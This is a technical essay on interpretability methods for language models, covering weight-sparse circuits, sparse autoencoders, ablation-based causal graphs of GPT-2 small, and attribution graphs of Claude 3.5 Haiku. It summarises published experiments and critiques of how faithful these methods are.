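Python strings can start with a single or a double quotation mark and have to end with the same one. In this task the string follows an opening bracket, so the model sees the token `("` or `('` and later has to predict `")` or `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues drew all of them. In outline:

```
opening token ──> neuron 985: any quote? ───────> key ────┐
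      │                                                   │
      └─────────> neuron 460: double (+) ───────> value ──┼──> closing
                              or single (−)               │    quote
last token ─────> constant ─────────────────────> query ──┘
```

The steps are as follows:

1. The opening token sets one residual channel if it contains a double quotation mark and another if it contains a single one.
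2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. Neuron 985 is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. Neuron 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses neuron 985 as its *key*, which determines how much attention a position receives, and neuron 460 as its *value*, the content it copies. The last token sends out a *query*, which the head compares with all the keys. The query is always positive, so the head picks the position with the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
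4. The head writes the copied value into a residual channel at the last token. A positive value raises the score for `")` and a negative one raises the score for `')`.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for a general audience, describes this as remembering the type of quotation mark and reproducing it at the end.

Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account outside the task. Replacing the query with a constant on all kinds of Python code increased the model's loss by about a fifth as much as setting the query to zero, so "always positive" is a good but inexact simplification. The channel that the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked this example because it was so clean, and that other nodes respond to several things.

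The drawing shows the whole circuit for the task, but it leaves out most of its components' other connections. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think 41 is still few enough that someone could work out the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

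A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects open brackets and averages the result over all earlier tokens. Another head makes the model output two brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

This mechanism should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. If the threshold is 0.1, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above it, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full, unpruned model makes this mistake. They also put unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model close the list with two brackets instead of one. Dense models of similar ability also mistook long nested lists for flat ones.

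I think this is stronger evidence for the drawing than the circuit's low loss, because it involves the whole model and inputs that weren't used in pruning.

However, this drawing is less complete than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the account above leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

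### Whether pruning finds the circuit the model uses

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But the pruned circuits often did something different from the model they came from.

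In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that continues a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The task is nonsense, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. In another circuit, a node responded to female names after pruning, although it had responded to male names in the full model.

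The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs nevertheless produced a circuit that used only the second rule.

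Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have produced more faithful circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism therefore does not show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong. Drori directs it at the pruning algorithm, not at sparse training. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that averages are a lenient test. Good circuits were much harder to find when they replaced the removed nodes with values from random training text.

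A commenter on Drori's post explained that pruning can mislead because an algorithm that can remove many nodes at once can choose ones whose effects cancel out in just the right way. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the unselected nodes to remove, to try to make the circuit fail. A faithful circuit should still work whichever of those nodes are removed.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. On text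 that the language model had not seen, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had rules that passed reliably, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

Sparsity therefore makes single edges easier to label, but most of the nonzero ones still lack a reliable label. Some may just need more expressive rules than the short ones. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, rules about the current token alone failed completely, while a rule that could look back eight tokens passed. Even a successful rule only describes when a weight matters and doesn't explain what it computes.

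### The cost of sparsity and the link to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and computations with scattered nonzero weights cannot use the circuits built for this. Better software would help, but they argue that sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists as a challenge.

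Leading commercial models are unlikely to be built this way, so the method's usefulness depends largely on whether a sparse model can explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with *bridges*, small maps that translate activations between the sparse model and an existing dense model at every layer. They changed one channel in the sparse model from its double-quote value to its single-quote value and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect.

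Gao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and they cover only two hand-picked channels and a four-layer dense model. The results suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that the bridge can translate, but they do not establish that the dense model closes strings with the same two steps, since two networks can compute differently with the same representation.

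Making an existing model sparse does not remove this doubt. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses further training to make the attention in models such as GPT-2 sparse. The attention patterns of the sparse and dense versions matched only to a limited degree, though more than by chance. The paper presents reorganising the attention as the purpose of the method, but a drawing of the sparse version is therefore not just a simpler drawing of the original.

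Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original weights. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ define a new unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. In models of up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B), replacing one matrix at a time with these units reproduced the behaviour on a task with fewer edges than competing methods needed. When all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small were replaced at once, small errors accumulated, and the nonzero values had to be retrained to correct for this. The method takes far less compute than training a sparse model from scratch, but the new units only approximate what the original weights compute, so it gives up the exactness that made sparse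 networks attractive to draw.

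## A causal graph of GPT-2 small measured by switching features off

The language models now in use were not trained to have sparse weights, so researchers who want to draw one as a graph of readable units have to find those units after training. They usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns directions in activation space from the trained model's activations.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

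Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained autoencoders on two small Pythia models. Their autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and computes

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b) \qquad \hat{x} = M^Tc$$

Each row of $M$ is a direction, and each number in $c$ is the activation of one feature. The output $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimises

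$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i$$

The first term penalises the distance between the reconstruction and the original. The second penalises active features, which pushes most of them to zero. The autoencoder usually has many more features than $x$ has numbers, so it has room for one direction per concept despite superposition.

The earlier example of three concepts stored in two numbers shows the benefit and the drawback. Let the rows of $M$ be the directions A, B and C, with no bias. If only A is present, the stored numbers are (1, 0), the features are (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. Each feature has a single label, which the first stored number lacked. If A and B are both present, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87) and the features are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right features are active, but the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half as long as the original.

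*Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Cunningham and colleagues tested features for interpretability automatically. GPT-4 described a feature from text that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and real activations. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, features scored well above single coordinates and other decompositions in early layers, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

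People also find features easier to label than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of units from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. However, their "neurons" included coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the comparison favors features more than one limited to MLP neurons would.

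### What the reconstruction leaves out

When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with a reconstruction made from their features, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. The features had therefore lost information that the model used.

Bloom, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published a better set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their reconstructions explained 99% of the variance in the first layer's activations and 91% to 93% in the last two. Replacing the activations at one layer with their reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57.

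These errors do more harm than the share of variance explained suggests. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared each reconstruction with a random vector equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, at every layer. According to a summary of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by the research institute IAIFI, a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error's variance. That half probably consists of features that the autoencoder could learn but has not, while the other half is still unexplained.

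The researcher's settings also affect which features exist. Cunningham and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and found a smooth tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, with no clearly best setting. They regard this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations into features.

### Ablating every feature in turn

Cunningham and colleagues ended their paper with a small graph. They took a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis, ablated each feature in the layer before it, and drew edges from those whose removal weakened it most. They then repeated this for the earlier layers. The post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* asks whether ordinary forward passes are generally this easy to read. Its procedure has six steps:

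1. Choose a prompt and a position in it. The main example is "Copyright (C", read at the last token, "C". GPT-2 small gives a closing parenthesis a probability of 82.3% there.
2. Attach an autoencoder to the residual stream at each of the 12 layers. The post apparently uses Bloom's set.
3. Set one feature to zero and continue the forward pass.
4. Record how much the activation of every feature at the next layer changes. This change, with its sign, is the weight of the edge.
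5. Repeat this for every feature in every layer.
6. Keep a fixed number of the largest edges between each pair of layers, then discard those that do not join up into paths of at least two edges.

The first autoencoder has 24,576 features, according to its page, *0-RES-JB*, on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. With 11 pairs of adjacent layers, one graph takes about 270,000 ablations. Most of them change nothing, because the feature is already at zero. Bloom found that between 12 and 71 features were active on an average token, depending on the layer. This makes zero a more natural replacement value than it was for neurons, but the graph can only include features that are active on this prompt.

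The post's code subtracts only the ablated feature's contribution from the residual stream, rather than replacing the stream with the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error stays in the forward pass. This keeps the rest of the computation intact, but the drawing has no node for the error, and a reader cannot tell how much of the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Four graphs and their tests

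The procedure produced four graphs for "Copyright (C". One was labelled "parentheticals", two "C-words" and one "acronyms", based on the text that activates their features and the tokens those features promote. The acronym graph and one of the C-word graphs shared two features in layer 11 but pushed them in opposite directions.

To test each label, the author chose a new prompt that matched it and ablated all the features on a path from the graph at once. The author also ablated a control path, consisting of feature 0 in each of the same layers. The table gives the probability of the model's most likely next token before ablation, and the change in percentage points.

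| Label | End of the prompt | Favourite token | Before | Path ablated | Control ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheticals | "begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words | "a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words | "a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

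The acronym result is convincing because the control had almost no effect, while the real ablation shifted the model's predictions toward endings such as "irms", which form ordinary words beginning with F.

The evidence for the C-word labels is much weaker, since ablating arbitrary features reduced the likelihood of "NET" as much as ablating the features in the graphs. The tokens that became more likely instead are slightly more informative. Ablating the path from the first C-word graph raised the full stop and the comma, as if the model no longer treated "C" as the beginning of a word, which fits the label. Ablating the path from the second raised "ri" and "rain", which also continue a word beginning with C. It mostly lowered endings in capitals, such as "NET", "IO" and "TV", so the second graph looks more like one for abbreviations.

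For the parentheses graph, ablating one feature in each of layers 3 to 7 removed all the probability from the closing parenthesis and added 32.6 points to an opening one. These features clearly affect the prediction, but their label is less certain. In the test sentence, "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with", the parenthesis is mentioned as a symbol and doesn't open a parenthetical remark. The result therefore fits the label "a closing parenthesis comes next" at least as well as "this text is inside parentheses". A prompt that stops in the middle of a long parenthetical remark would distinguish the two labels, because no closing parenthesis is due there.

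Two broader tests failed. When the author kept only the features in a graph and ablated all the others, the model's output became meaningless, and the author accepted that the graphs cannot be complete circuits. The author also ablated features on hundreds of snippets of web text, where they should not have mattered, and found small, apparently random effects instead of none. A commenter suggested that almost every feature depends a little on almost every other, which would be expected if their directions are only nearly perpendicular.

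### Computation or storage

The post's main conclusion is that the residual stream works like a scratchpad, on which a few strong features carry over from layer to layer. The edges support this only indirectly. Suppose the residual stream contains direction A at layer 3, and layer 3 adds nothing to the stream, so it still contains A at layer 4. If we ablate A at layer 3, the matching feature at layer 4 falls from 1 to 0, and the graph gets a strong edge even though the layer between them added nothing. Cunningham and colleagues noticed in their graph that connected features often pointed in similar directions.

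*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* used a single autoencoder for all layers, which makes it easier to recognise the same feature at different layers. Over a large sample of text, many features were active at several layers, but on a single token they were more likely to be active at only one. So persistence probably does not explain every edge. We could find out which edges it explains by calculating how much of each effect the unchanged direction would produce alone, and subtracting that.

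The pruning also favours the conclusion, because the last step discards every edge that is not part of a longer path, so the graphs were bound to consist of chains. The post still shows that some of these chains have a consistent theme and a strong effect on the output, but it does not explain how the model computes any of the features. Its author says that this would require studying the layers that write them.

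### Estimating edges with gradients

Marks and colleagues put separate autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer of Pythia-70M, so their graphs can show which part of a layer produced a feature. For edges that run from one layer's residual stream to the next, they subtract the effects that pass through attention or the MLP, so that the graph doesn't count them twice. They draw features as rectangles and reconstruction errors as triangles.

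Instead of ablating each node, they estimate the result. For example, they compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and define $m$ as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If a node has the value $a$ on the first input and $a'$ on the second, the simplest estimate of its effect is

$$\widehat{IE} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}(a' - a)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give this estimate for every node at once. The estimate is inaccurate when the gradient changes between $a$ and $a'$, so Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the two values.

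In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron with inputs 3 and 1, the simple estimate for removing the first input is −6, while the true change is −5. If we instead average the gradient over ten evenly spaced points, it is 2 at eight of them and 0 at the other two, so the estimate becomes 1.6 × (−3) = −4.8.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to match "athlete", not "managers". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They point out that this comparison is unfair to neurons, because each error node holds a whole vector. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

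The researchers drew a smaller graph of 86 nodes so that they could label every feature by hand. In it, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause that separates the subject from its verb, and attention moves information about the subject to the last token of that clause. This graph is easy to understand, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, which means it reproduces about a fifth of the model's performance.

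### Editing a classifier by its features

The best evidence for the labels comes from an experiment in which wrong labels would have visibly worsened the result. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, inspected each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née". They ablated all 55 and tested the classifier on a balanced set of men and women in both professions.

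| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, and 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the combinations of profession and gender. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons well enough to choose between them, so they used the balanced data to decide which to ablate. Ablating those neurons still worked less well than ablating the features chosen by hand. Retraining the classifier after ablating the features brought it close to one trained on balanced data.

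The edit worked in practice, and it required no examples of male nurses or female professors. But the procedure uses the circuit only as a list of features, without any information about which feature influences which. The experiment therefore supports the nodes and their labels but does not test the edges.

Later researchers kept the idea of a feature graph but changed its nodes and edges. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku use transcoders and exactly linear edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the assumption that neurons make poor nodes.

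### Two sufficient causes can hide each other

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Mueller, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describes two problems with graphs built from interventions. One arises when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it, a test that removes one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke the bottle, because it still breaks each time.

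The same thing can happen in a network with two hidden neurons. If we change the outgoing weight of $h_2$ in the exclusive-or network from −2 to −1, the network computes

$$y = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

for inputs $a$ and $b$ that are zero or more. When both are 1, the output is 1. Removing $a$ gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and removing $b$ gives the same. Neither input gets an edge, although removing both lowers the output to 0. Gradients do not help, because the output stays at 1 all the way as $a$ falls from 1 to 0.

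Mueller recommends also activating a component on an input where it is normally inactive. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0, setting either one to 1 raises the output to 1, so both edges appear. Testing components in combination would work too, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. A related problem arises when one component suppresses another that could do its job. The backup has no visible effect until the researcher ablates the main component, as happens with some attention heads.

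It is unclear how often ablation misses causes in this way. Mueller says that nobody had yet demonstrated two simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, and that effects usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference. Yavuz later found that separate sets of neurons could each change a model's answer. This is close to such a demonstration, but Yavuz produced the effects by setting the neurons' values and did not find both sets causing the same answer in a normal forward pass.

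### Edges that do not add up to a chain

The other problem is that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. We can write this as a small network. Let $r$ be 1 if the boulder rolls, let $d = r$ stand for ducking, and let survival be

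$$s = 1 - \text{ReLU}(r - d)$$

With $r = 1$, the hiker ducks and $s = 1$. Setting only $d$ to 0 gives $s = 0$, so there is an edge from $d$ to $s$. Setting $r$ to 0 makes $d$ 0, so there is also an edge from $r$ to $d$, but $s$ is still 1.

Mueller expects most chains in neural networks to lack this guarantee, because a single feature is rarely the only route from an earlier feature to a later one. So a path of strong edges from layer 3 to layer 7 in GPT-2 small does not establish that the feature at layer 3 affects the one at layer 7. The test of the parentheses graph ablated all five features together, which shows that the group matters but not that the first feature acts through the others. A direct test would ablate only the first feature and measure the change in the last. If the path is one direction that persists unchanged, the effect probably reaches the last feature, but then the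 edges show the network storing the same information across layers.

Keeping only the nodes that affect the output would be a mistake. Marks and colleagues found a circuit that continues numbered lists, in which a layer 3 feature for "the next item" appeared with no incoming edges. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new graph, detectors for single numbers fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences. The graph also contained features for numbers inside citations, probably only because the text sample had many citations.

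## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The graphs of GPT-2 small showed which features persist from layer to layer, but not how the layers compute them. To draw the computation, researchers need nodes that describe what happens inside the MLPs and edges that do not each require a forward pass. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that provides both, in *Circuit Tracing*. The paper appeared together with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of case studies that applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic had released in October 2024.

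### Replacing the MLPs

While a sparse autoencoder restores the vector it reads, a *transcoder* reads the input of an MLP and tries to predict its output, so its features describe a step of the computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer* transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

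$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell) \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP. A JumpReLU returns its input if this is above a threshold, and zero otherwise. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

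$$L_{MSE} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}^\ell\| \cdot a_i^\ell)$$

The losses serve the same purposes as in a sparse autoencoder, with the real MLP output $y^\ell$ as the target. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strongly active feature barely increases the sparsity penalty, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The penalty also multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's outgoing weights. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the outgoing weights, the same rescaling that left the exclusive-or network's output unchanged.

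A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph because its features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced all of them with features in layer 1. This removes the kind of repetition that filled the graphs of GPT-2 small, but it can also hide real steps in the computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph has the wrong structure.

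Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku, so Haiku's attribution graphs are based on a less accurate approximation of the model.

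Replacing every MLP in the research model with the largest transcoder produces a model that predicts the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took these prompts at random from a public collection of text, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removed tokens they considered boring. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

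### An exact copy for a single prompt

A copy that matches the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers by which it divides the residual stream to control its size, and hold both fixed in the copy. At every layer and token, they then add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant, which appears in the graph as an *error node*.

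The local copy now reproduces all the activations and the output exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is little evidence of the features' quality. It would hold even if the transcoder's features never activated, because the error nodes would then supply the whole MLP output.

Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the edges simple. Once the weights that an attention head gives to other positions are fixed, the head only multiplies and adds. The influence of one feature on the input of another is therefore linear, and the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

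$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a *virtual weight*. This weight adds up all the direct routes from what the source writes to what the target reads, through the residual stream and through attention heads, but not through other features.

Suppose a feature on an earlier word has an activation of 3. An attention head at the last token gives that word a weight of 0.5, and the target reads what the head copies with a strength of 0.8. The virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the edge is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the target's other incoming edges add up to 0.5, its input is 1.7, and it is active if this exceeds its threshold. Unlike the ablation effects in GPT-2 small, the incoming edges always add up to the target's input. They also take less compute, since one backward pass gives all the edges into a target. The graph does not show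 why the head gave the word a weight of 0.5 and not 0.1.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They then add up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

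For example, suppose feature F supplies 60% of the output node's input, and a token supplies 10% directly and also supplies half of F's input. The token's influence on the output is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two large contributions that cancel, as in the exclusive-or network, both stay in the graph.

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This usually cuts nodes tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while the share of the behaviour the graph explains falls by 20%. Ameisen and colleagues call the 80% and 98% thresholds arbitrary. The table shows their effect on one acronym prompt. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

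| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers explore them in an interactive interface, where they can click on a feature to see text that activates it and the tokens it promotes. They label the features and group those with similar roles into *supernodes*. The diagrams in both papers show these supernodes, which means researchers simplified the graphs by hand after the algorithm pruned them.

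### Completing an acronym

The research model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this answer, three features are active on "Digital", which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The only thing that matters here is that the word starts with D, and all three promote the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one group. The main paths look like this:

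```
"Digital"   ──> say D_ ──┐
                         ├──> say DA_ ──┐
"Analytics" ──> say _A ──┘              ├──> say DAG ──> "DAG"

│
"Group"     ──> say G at the end ───────┘
```

Attention heads carry information from each word to the last token, where features promote that word's first letter in the right position. Later features combine the letters. The sketch leaves out the direct edges from each group to the output, and two groups of features, one that recognises acronyms and one that recognises acronyms beginning with N. These also raise the score of "DAG".

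"National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model has to work out that the N already stands for it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. Neither the graph nor their intervention experiments provide evidence for this explanation, because both keep the attention patterns fixed.

To test the paths, the researchers reversed the sign of all the activations in one group of features and measured the effect on the other groups. Suppressing the features for a word weakened those for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" at this strength hardly changed the output, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to see an effect. They note that this group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

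Some of these results were almost inevitable. Ameisen and colleagues overwrite the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. With attention fixed, the weights used to draw an edge almost determine the direct effect of one feature on the next. The main test is whether the change travels further, from "Analytics" through "say _A" to the later features and the output.

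### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a final word that rhymes and makes sense.

An important part of the graph for the word "rabbit" was on the line break before the second line. There, before the model had written any of that line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The same "rabbit" features appeared in the graph for the word "like", where they promoted features for comparisons. The model seemed to be choosing words that would lead to "rabbit".

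Lindsey and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had taken from another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the probability of the final word only at the line break.
- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit".
- They added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with the added word.

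The last test is the most convincing because it uses poems other than the one in the graph and measures the text the model writes. In one poem whose first line ends in "light", adding the "green" feature overrode the rhyme and produced a line ending in "verdant green". The "rabbit" label may still be a little too precise, since one line listed as a success for it ends in "hare".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder had failed to learn the missing features or whether the model does not always plan.

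### Repeating the test on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on Haiku, because the model and its transcoder are not public. *Circuit Tracing* came with open code for the interface and an estimate of the computing time needed to train a transcoder. Training one with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, a graphics chip for AI work. One with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours. Other researchers have since published transcoders for small open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, uses a public transcoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B with about 2.5 million features, and obtains the graphs from Neuronpedia. These graphs also have fixed attention patterns.

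*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used public transcoders to look for the planning site in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, the interventions worked at only one position, but here it was the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word (or one token earlier, in one of the seven setups). An effect there does not require planning, because the added feature can promote its word directly. Only two of the setups made the added word likely enough to change what the model would write.

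In 703 of 720 samples, adding the feature at the line break while the model wrote the whole line made the added word the first word of the line and left the intended target, the rhyme at the end, unchanged.

One possible reason is that Jacopin found the features differently, by searching for those that promote a particular word, and may have missed features that represent a plan. In a further experiment without transcoders, Jacopin replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for another rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. If these models had stored the rhyme at the line break, the replacement should have changed it far more often.

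Jacopin describes this as a limit on how far the finding about Haiku extends. It does not contradict that finding, which concerns a much larger model. Jacopin also cites 2026 work by Hanna and Ameisen, who did find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that planning emerges as models grow.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

The rhyme experiments tested a few hand-picked paths, but Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs of the research model more broadly. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and compared its effect on later features with its influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects in the model. Some of this agreement probably comes from direct edges, where the intervention almost guarantees it.

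They then made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both measures became much worse over the following layers, with errors in the size of the response growing faster than errors in its direction. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the activations better, were if anything slightly less faithful by this test.

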